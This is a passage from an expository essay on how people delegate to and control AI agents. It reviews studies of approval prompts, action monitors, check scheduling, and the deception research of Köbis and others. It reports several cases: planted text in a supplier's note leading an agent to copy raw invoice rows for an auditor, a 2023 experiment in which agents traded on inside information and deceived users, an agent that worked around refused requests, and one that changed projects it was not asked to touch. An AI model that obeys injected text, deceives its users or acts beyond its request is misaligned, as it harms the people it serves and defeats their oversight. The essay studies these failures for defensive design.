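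Leila's agent would run the same risk if it could both search her inbox for the conference dates and charge her card. Someone posing as the organisers might email her to ask for a deposit, and the agent could pay it without breaking either permission. She would be safer if the program that reads her email could not make payments. A mandate limited to a flight and a hotel would also help, because it would not cover a deposit. A stricter design, known as object capabilities, gives each component only the powers it has explicitly been given. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this design from end to end.

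### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Permitted actions can add up to something forbidden even when there is no confused deputy. If Leila's bank caps single payments at £600, a £340 flight and a £280 hotel are both allowed, although together they exceed her budget by £20.

Privacy restrictions can fail in the same way. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the user could detect the problem only from the file's history, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show.

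Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and tracks which files derive from which. Their prompt shows reviewers the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action and, above the buttons, the consequence. In this case, the consequence was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers can open the evidence and must judge for themselves whether the action breaks the restriction.

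To test the design, they asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each participant saw one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
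| The original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, which also more than doubled the time they needed. The evidence that arranging the facts helps further is weaker. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Unsafe requests were also unusually common in the study, and people who see only one in a thousand may stop reading even a well-written prompt.

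The monitor was more effective when it blocked actions by itself. In tests with two small language models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120 with the monitor. But the monitor relies on a full record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete.

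### Commands instead of effects

The prompts that coding agents show in everyday use often resemble the weakest ones in that experiment. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from software issue trackers, forums and social media. The reports cover 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command, but the user could not tell from it what the command would do.

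One agent was asked to replace a single word in a file, and its approval prompt displayed a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Someone who approves the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` approves everything inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

People file reports when something has gone wrong, so we cannot use these counts to estimate how often prompts mislead users in general. But the reports show that a person can approve exactly what is on the screen and still authorise something they would have refused. For Leila, the equivalent would be a prompt that showed the booking site's internal fare code but not that the ticket was non-refundable.

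Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to show users what an agent has changed while they can still reject it. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and requires advance permission only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. This works because a computer can keep the old version of a file. Leila could similarly back out if an airline held a fare for a day without charge, but not once she had paid for the ticket.

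### What people think they have allowed

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. Several could see results, such as changed files, but knew little about how the agent had produced them.

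Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. These preferences conflict whenever a folder contains a password file, because read-only access to the folder exposes the passwords. Read-only access can lead to a leak that nobody can undo, even though it feels harmless because it changes nothing.

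Practitioners also judged requests by whether they suited the task, but most permission systems record this poorly. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had permission to change those projects but had not been asked to, much as Leila's agent could use her travel account to book a second trip she hadn't requested.

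Refusals can also be ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by other means. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. If Leila declines a £280 hotel by pressing "deny", the agent cannot determine whether she dislikes that hotel, thinks the price is too high, or has decided not to travel.

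The samples consisted of volunteers who described their own behaviour, and they may read prompts less carefully than they report. Among them, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access.

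## Fine-grained control and control through goals, plans and limits

Someone who asks for finer control, as many of Salerno and colleagues' practitioners did, may want to make smaller decisions, give more detailed instructions, or receive messages from the system more often. These are easy to confuse because all three happen at once when a person does a job by hand, but software can separate them.

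### Three senses of "fine-grained"

Suppose Tomás, who organises the conference in Lisbon, has an agent draw up the timetable for a day of twenty talks. The unit of decision can be one talk, a session of five talks or the whole day. The language of command can be exact ("Okafor at 9.20 in Room 2") or loose ("a sensible order"). And the agent can consult him after every talk, after every session or only when the timetable is finished. Each of these can change without the others:

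| What Tomás does | Unit of decision | Language | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in a form with a time and room for each talk, which the agent then enters | One talk | Exact | Once, at the start |
| Asks for a sensible order and approves each talk as the agent places it | One talk | Loose | Twenty times |
| Asks for a sensible day and accepts or rejects the finished timetable | Whole day | Loose | Once, at the end |
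| Writes two pages of rules and looks at the whole draft after each change | Whole day | Exact | Many times |

With the form, Tomás decides every slot but cannot react if the agent enters the third one wrongly. If he approves each talk, he can stop that error before it spreads, although he has told the agent almost nothing about what he wants. A company that responds to complaints about control by adding approval prompts consults its users more often but gives them no better way to say what they want.

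A person can also move between high-level and detailed control during a task. In the textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) describe four levels at which a driver might share control with a car: choosing the destination, choosing a manoeuvre such as a merge, keeping a distance, and steering. They compare sharing control to riding a horse, where the rider can leave the reins loose on a familiar route but tightens them when the horse does something unwanted.

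### The debate of 1997

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether people should keep operating software themselves or hand tasks to programs that act for them. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, take small reversible steps and see the result at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, and users moved sliders until only a few suitable films were left.

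Shneiderman argued that people who can see their options and predict the effect of each action feel in control, and are then willing to take responsibility for their decisions. They also notice things that no programmer would have told an agent to look for. When he plotted 4,700 youth-justice cases, some odd lines turned out to represent young people whom the police had brought in together on drug charges. He worried that describing agents as intelligent and autonomous makes the computer seem responsible for failures that programmers or operators cause.

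Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory replied that the web was too large and changeable to put on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that people had more and more to keep track of and, beyond a certain workload, had to delegate. Her software agents learned a user's habits, took the initiative and kept running while the user did something else. One could sell a second-hand CD for a user who told it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only towards the end of two months. Maes added that people don't want to do some jobs at all. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would leave the repair to a mechanic, and she didn't mind giving up control over the details if the result was good enough.

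Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes wanted users to understand their agents and to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", like the controls that adjust a car's engine, as long as pressing the pedal had a predictable effect. Maes thought they disagreed partly because he studied professionals with well-organised data and she studied untrained people on the web. She also limited her case to errors that do little harm, such as a poor suggestion of a web page, so her argument is weaker for an agent that spends money or deletes files.

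Shneiderman later added a story about his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. A colleague used it to photograph the debate, but it focused on the poster behind the speakers, so almost every picture was useless. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera properly, but he also blamed the colleague and perhaps the manufacturer, whose design gave no warning.

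### Calling a play

Maes could tell her mechanic "fix the car" or "replace the left brake pad". Christopher Miller, who worked on delegation with Raja Parasuraman and others, wanted people to have the same freedom with machines. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a "playbook" of named plans that the person and the software both know, like the plays of an American football team. One prototype planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft:

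1. The operator selects a play, such as "airfield denial".
2. The operator supplies four facts that the play requires: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. The operator can then hand the plan over for completion, or open any part of it and settle the details, such as whether the aircraft approach in formation.
4. The planning software fills in the rest within those choices. If it cannot, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's range, it reports this.

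An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify the plan down to the simplest actions the aircraft could perform.

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction. Tomás would set a goal by asking for a timetable that ends by five o'clock, and a plan by asking for a keynote followed by four sessions. He could also rule something out (no talks in the basement), require something (Okafor speaks after lunch), or state a policy (speakers' travel plans matter more than room size). An agent given only a goal may use any means to reach it, but an agent given a plan has to follow it whatever the outcome.

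The supervisor in Miller's scheme keeps overall responsibility and enough authority to match. The supervisor must also know what the subordinate can do and share a vocabulary with it. The vocabulary takes the most work because somebody has to write the plays beforehand. The prototype's users could not yet add their own plays, so they had none for situations that nobody had foreseen.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control or both. The paper reports that this flexibility improved performance. The result may not carry over to messier work, because a simple game has few situations that a playbook fails to cover.

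### High automation with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels because each step towards automation on that scale takes control away from the person. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends high levels of both, which he expects to make systems more reliable, safe and trustworthy. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the same axes to distinguish two failures: over-automation (too little human control) and over-control (too little automation).

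Shneiderman's claim is false if control means choosing the steps, because the person doesn't choose the steps that the software chooses. It can be true if control means, as it does for Flemisch and colleagues, having enough influence to make the situation go the way one prefers. Even then, the person must be able to express what matters in the commands available, and the system must follow those commands predictably. The person must also either learn of a departure in time to correct it or have set limits that hold without anyone watching.

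Suppose a speaker cancels and the agent rebuilds the timetable in a second. Tomás still has a high degree of control if his rules cover what he cares about, the agent follows them, and he sees the new version before the audience does. An insulin pump that calculates doses from simple inputs has to meet the same conditions.

Speed makes the last condition hard to meet. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that destabilise a market before any trader can react, which leaves the traders' authority meaningless. As with emergency braking, people have to set limits beforehand, such as a cap on losses that separate software enforces.

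People can therefore have a high degree of control over a highly automated system, but adding automation doesn't by itself give them that control. A person who delegates the steps loses control over them, which is harmless only if the steps don't matter to that person.

### When an agent should ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the frequency of consultation as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use existing agents for jobs such as planning a trip or editing an image. Most dealt with errors in the same way:

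1. **Confirm:** they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it was wrong, they went back to the beginning and looked through the steps until they found the first error.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated everything from that step onwards.

The model assigns a time to each part of this cycle and a probability that the agent performs each step correctly. One wrong step makes every later state wrong. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is the sum of:

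- the time to confirm the state after step *j*;
- the probability that there is no error by then, multiplied by the shortest expected time from *j* to the end;
- for each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, the probability that the first error occurs at *m*, multiplied by the time to diagnose steps *i* + 1 to *m*, correct *m*, redo *m* to *j*, and finish the task from *m* − 1.

The objective is to minimise the expected time until the user has confirmed a fully correct result. An algorithm starts from the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best places for the other checks.

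Tomás's timetable can serve as a simplified case. Suppose each start time depends on the previous talk, and the agent has a 5% chance of misplacing each talk. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one error. Suppose also, as in one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, that Tomás takes 10 seconds for a confirmation and 3 seconds to inspect one talk, and that the agent takes 10 seconds to redo a talk.

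If the agent misplaces the third talk and Tomás looks only at the end, he inspects three talks and waits for the agent to redo eighteen, which takes 189 seconds. If he checks every five talks, the agent has to redo only three, and the repair takes 39 seconds. On average, allowing for further errors when the agent repeats a step, the times in seconds are:

| When Tomás checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
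|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every talk | 210.5 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 224.2 |
| After every five talks | 50.5 | 8.9 | 31.6 | 91.0 |
| Only at the end | 20.5 | 24.7 | 110.5 | 155.7 |

These totals leave out the agent's first pass and the time Tomás spends explaining corrections, which are the same on average in all three cases. Checking every five talks is fastest because it avoids both frequent confirmations and long repairs. But the fastest interval depends on the numbers. If Tomás needed only one second to confirm a result, checking after every talk would take about 35 seconds and checking every five about 45.

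The agent's reliability matters even more. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and only at the end when it got 99% right. The model also assumes that users recognise an error when they check. Participants failed to recognise it in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, and approval fatigue could make this more common when checks are frequent.

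Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent while it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task once with a single check at the end and once with the checks the model recommended. The recommended checks cut the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They shortened completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when it came late.

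The saving would probably be smaller in practice. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks in those runs only take time. The experiment supports checking along the way, but participants did not try any other schedule with intermediate checks, so it doesn't show that people do better with the model's schedule than with a simple rule such as "every five steps". In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best rate.

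### What minimising time leaves out

The calculation assumes that the agent can correct any error by redoing the step. Suppose Tomás's agent, while arranging the talks, mistakenly tells a speaker that her talk is cancelled, and she gives up her flight. A check three steps later would find the error, but redoing the step would not get her to Lisbon. The model schedules checks after actions, but an irreversible action needs a check beforehand.

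Greater accuracy does not remove this problem. An agent that gets 99% of steps right still makes at least one error in about 15% of 16-step tasks. If one of those errors deletes the only copy of a file, a user who checks at the end will find out too late to prevent the loss.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for time. They suggest adding money, emotional strain and risk, and requiring checks on high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Adding a penalty for harm would move checks towards the dangerous steps, but someone would have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a leaked medical record. A mandatory check avoids that calculation but still requires someone to identify the dangerous actions in advance, a problem that Feng and colleagues left open for their approver.

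### Unstated constraints and unknown means

When an agent consults its user less often, the original command has to cover more. If Tomás asks for a timetable that ends by five o'clock, the agent might leave out lunch, which he didn't mention because any human assistant would have kept it.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls such shared assumptions a "backplane". In American football, a captain who calls a "Hail Mary", a long pass to players who have run far down the field, doesn't need to add that nobody may shoot the opposing team. Listing every assumption would amount to writing a program, and the captain would lose the speed that makes a play useful. Miller suggests building some of these assumptions into the machine. For example, a drone could warn its pilot before it starts a play that will leave it short of fuel. This helps with constraints that a designer has thought of,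 but an agent designed to account for lunch may still put two feuding speakers on the same panel.

A person who controls automation at a high level also loses knowledge of how it does the work. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. The remedy is to agree on what the person needs to be told. A supervising anaesthetist, for example, reviews the initial plans, then wants regular updates and to be interrupted immediately if something departs significantly from those plans.

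Such reports are useful only if they are honest, which is no longer safe to assume. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines had so far never tried to mislead a supervisor about whether they were following instructions. But in a 2023 experiment, language-model agents under pressure to make a profit traded on inside information and deceived their users.

Not knowing how an agent reached a goal is harmless if any method is acceptable. It matters if Tomás's agent persuades speakers to change slots by falsely telling them that everyone else has agreed. Tomás did not ask the agent to lie, and he could not tell from the finished timetable that it had, though some people may prefer not to know.

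### Distance from the act

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a paper in *Nature*, tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out how. In the first study, 597 participants had to report ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60. Köbis and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one of four conditions:

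| How the participant made the reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules: which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data from three sets: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

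In a second study, with 801 participants, those in the machine conditions could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, and their honesty fell in almost the same way.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily participants can cheat without seeing themselves as liars. This is hard for someone who has to enter an explicit rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine. However, because the rules spell out the lie, this explanation doesn't account for the fall from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Delegation itself may make cheating easier, even when the instruction is exact.

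The dial had five settings between its two extremes, and a participant who chose one of them may not have had any particular false report in mind. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the wording and the sorting cannot explain it. But the stakes were a few cents and no particular victim lost money, so the exact percentages would probably differ for an executive who tells pricing software to maximise profit.

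In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. This was close to the share who cheated when they set explicit rules, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human agents. The form of the command therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives it. Ordinary language allows vague requests but, unlike a dial, also lets people be specific.

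A human subordinate may also refuse. In the die task and a similar task about declaring income for tax, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Newer models may behave differently, but for these four the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions. Somebody has to foresee the particular form of cheating to write such a ban, and a person who sets only a goal doesn't need to think about that.

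## Why people often choose higher-level control

About half of the participants in Köbis and colleagues' second study let a machine report their die rolls when they could have done it themselves. Many designers expect people to delegate more often than that. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that roboticists often assume home robots should be fully autonomous, though it is unclear whether the people who live with them would agree.

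Whether people appear to prefer high-level control depends partly on how their preference is measured. Someone may say in a survey that she would let an agent book all her trips, which is a stated preference. If she turns on automatic approval, that is an observed choice. She may be glad or sorry about that choice once she sees the bookings. If the setting stays on for a year because she has forgotten about it, that is habit and poor evidence of what she would choose today.

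### A robot that assigns the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, expected people to be happiest if they shared decisions with a robot. Their 24 participants each joined a robot and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Someone had to fetch and check each kit, and someone had to build it. The robot could only fetch. Each participant tried three ways of dividing the work, in varying order:

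| Who assigned the tasks | Time to plan the work | Time to assemble the model |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s |

The robot's plans were quicker to make and carry out. In a longer paper with the same title, Gombolay and colleagues report that participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they assigned them all themselves. One participant said planning for three workers had been a headache. But another found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some wanted the robot to assign tasks while people kept the right to override it.

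These ratings measure satisfaction after a single session of about 90 minutes. The participants came from a university campus and did not risk losing their jobs to a robot. The manual option was also unusually laborious, because they had to divide sixteen subtasks among three workers on a blank sheet of paper, as quickly as possible and without practice. They might have minded planning less if software had warned them of bottlenecks. When they chose their own tasks, they also took on about 12% more work than the robot gave them, so they may have liked the robot's plan partly because it gave them less to do. However, satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how long they were idle.

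A second experiment replaced the robot with a person, who pretended to plan the work with pen and paper while the experimenters secretly used the same algorithm. The division of authority significantly affected only two questionnaire items, those about the team's performance and speed. So participants do not seem to have had a general wish for someone else to assign their work. They may have liked the robot better as a planner because it was otherwise a slow assistant that could do only half the job.

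### What users of a coding agent do

Most evidence of what people actually choose comes from the companies that run the systems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks users to approve each action but lets them switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did it in over 40%.

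Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Baum and Laux's terms, they move from acting as a gate for every action to keeping a switch they can use to stop the agent. A newcomer who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because refusing the next action has the same effect.

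Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that customers can safely let it do more. Outsiders cannot check the figures against the underlying records. Even if the figures are accurate, they could have other explanations. If people who disliked letting an agent work alone stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody had changed their mind.

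The interruption rate per turn is also a poor measure of how closely people watch. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as newcomers' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than the newcomers' 5%. People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample that Anthropic's own model classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In another 7%, the users had enough help to continue alone. The rise in interruptions shows that some people who approve actions automatically still watch the agent, but it doesn't show that they catch the errors that matter.

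### Where people want the last word

Programmers can usually undo an agent's mistakes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) examined what people want from AI in other parts of their lives, using a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, and each participant rated one from each area. Participants were asked to assume that an AI could do the whole task and to say how much of it they would want the AI to do.

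Participants wanted the AI to do everything in 15.0% of the ratings and nothing in 16.0%. Most answers fell in between, and "a lot" was the most common at 25.8%. Participants wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health, where 31.8% wanted none. These are stated preferences about hypothetical systems that were assumed to work, and most participants already liked AI. They also didn't have to pay for the automation they chose, and in about 30% of the ratings they would have paid nothing for a monthly service that did the task.

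Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to ask before confirming it. However, only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers explicitly reserved a right to review, choose, approve or override. That figure probably understates how many people want the final say, because they were asked how the AI should do the task, and many may take their own veto for granted. Still, the figure does not show that most of them want a veto, and people who wanted no AI at all were not asked the question.

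*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a date in a folder, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, but 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor.

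All 20 students objected in writing that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something without permission, even if it did it well. The evidence does not fully support this term. They inferred the regret from written comments and did not measure it on a scale. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it, so at least that student had given permission and wanted a chance to withdraw it. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70, so some of the unhappiness may have been with the writing.

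Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people mind actions that reach someone else and cannot be undone more than they mind high stakes alone. Students were relaxed about the assignment check, which was supposed to have the highest stakes. But the agent only told them which file to submit, so they could still look at the file before submitting it. This shows that people can accept an agent's help with an important decision when they take the last step themselves, but not that the students would have let the agent submit the assignment. The students also did all the tasks in the same order, which may have affected their reactions.

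In the American survey, communication was the area in which participants most often wanted the AI to do the entire task (25.3% of ratings). This can be consistent with the students' wish to approve an email, because a person may want an agent to write the whole message and still want to decide whether to send it.

### Risk and the sense of agency

Psychologists call a person's feeling that they are causing what happens a sense of agency. Yang and colleagues studied how this feeling changes when a robot works in someone's home. They showed 21 people at an American university a video of a household robot and described four versions of it. For each version, participants rated how much control, free will and responsibility they would feel, among other things. The ratings, which run from 1 to 5, are those that Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicts:

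| Version of the robot | Sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it tasks, which it then does by itself | 2.5 |
| It works by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

The robot's autonomy mattered less than whose wishes it followed. It made almost no difference whether an outsider had programmed the robot to act by itself or was steering it. The model predicts that users who trusted the hired operator would rate that version about 2.6, the same as the robot they had taught. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. But the description of the user-taught robot also said that users could take over with a controller whenever they were dissatisfied. The description of the manufacturer's version did not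 mention this, so the difference may be due to the override as much as to the teaching.

Participants then ranked the four versions for tasks of varying risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred one of the two autonomous versions. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, steering the robot themselves was the most common first choice. They overwhelmingly wanted to steer it when it had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or bring them prescription medicine, and they ranked the manufacturer's autonomous version last. No one used an actual robot, and all participants were under 35. Some ranked remote steering lower because they doubted they could do it well, which would be a more serious problem if they were steering a real robot to make food for a child with allergies.

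People's preference for high-level control has limits. They are often content to hand over the steps of tedious work when they can inspect the result before it has consequences, but many want the final say over an action that affects someone else or might injure a family member. Most of this evidence comes from students, programmers and people who already use AI. Factory workers whose schedules a robot would set, and older people who need a robot's help every day, may feel differently.

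### Why people let go

People save attention by leaving the individual steps to the machine, and this is the best supported reason for choosing higher-level control. Gombolay and colleagues' participants took about five minutes to assign work that the robot planned in half a minute. Approving actions also takes more attention as their number grows. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. If caution alone determined how closely people supervise, involvement should be higher in complex tasks, where more can go wrong. However, Anthropic could not see any checks that its customers made later, so the real gap may be smaller.

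Experts seem to leave an agent alone for longer stretches than novices do, which suggests that lack of expertise is not the main reason people delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent when the user seemed to be an expert at the task, compared with about 5 when the user seemed to be a novice.

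Experts may delegate more because they can give instructions that guide an agent through many steps. An accountant who states exactly which rules a script must enforce has made many of the decisions before the agent starts. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions with novices, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users of intermediate or greater expertise.

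A language model rated both the users' expertise and the outcomes. Precise instructions were one sign of expertise, so it is hard to separate knowledge of a subject from skill at writing prompts. Lack of expertise does not explain why the people best able to control the details so often leave them to the agent. It may still explain why people delegate a task at all, since someone who could not write a program by hand has no detailed control to give up.

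In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to automate. Participants who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, after adjustment for their other answers. Those who had already used AI for a task also wanted it to do more. But participants answered the questions about trust and automation at the same time, so both answers may reflect a single attitude, and the survey cannot establish whether trust or the desire for automation came first.

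The growth of automatic approval in Claude Code looks more like trust earned by experience. A user who has checked 500 actions and found nearly all of them sound has good reason to check fewer. But approval fatigue would produce the same growth, because a user who has stopped reading the prompts loses nothing by switching them off. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether people return to manual approval after the agent makes a serious mistake, or when they move to riskier work. Users whose trust rests on evidence should be more likely to switch back than those acting out of habit.

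People might also delegate to escape blame. Köbis and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can find distance from an act attractive. That concerns how people see themselves, but they may care more about what a manager or a court will say. By contrast, some of Yang and colleagues' participants said that deciding to buy and use a robot would make them responsible for it even when it acted by itself, and that this increased their sense of agency. If Elish is right that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, people who delegate to avoid blame may still be blamed.

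Defaults complicate all these explanations. Claude Code starts by asking about every action, so users who want fewer interruptions have to change the settings. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to a preference they always had. A default that asks too often can also lead people to give up more control than they would like. Someone who can choose only between approving fifty harmless file searches and letting the agent act without asking may choose the latter, even if they want to be asked before it sends an email. Of the 20 students who used OpenClaw, 15 asked for better previews before actions and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, but few wanted the agent to ask before it searched a folder.

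A company could measure the effect of defaults by randomly assigning new users different starting settings. If most people in both the automatic-approval and manual-approval groups kept the setting they were given, their settings would be weak evidence of what they preferred. A third group could start with prompts only for irreversible actions, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for high-stakes steps. How many of them changed the setting, and in which direction, would be better evidence of how much control people want than a choice between approving everything manually and approving everything automatically.

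### A small adjustment

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they looked for a way to reduce this aversion. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and earned more money for more accurate forecasts. They had to choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect.

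Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, and people still favored the adjustable algorithm when they could move each forecast by at most two percentile points. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome but not necessarily greater control. Participants who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

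Suppose an algorithm places a student at the 60th percentile, and a teacher who can adjust the forecast by only two points is convinced that the 80th is right. The teacher can raise the forecast to 62, which is still 18 points short. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the teacher has some influence but no control. Making the adjustment gives the teacher a sense of agency but little power to change the forecast.

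Suppose a school offers a place to every student with a forecast of 61 or more. The same two-point adjustment now lets the teacher decide whether this student gets in, but the teacher still can't change the outcome for a student with a forecast of 40. The value of a limited adjustment therefore depends on how many cases are close enough to the threshold for it to change the decision, and on whether the person is likely to know better than the algorithm in those cases.

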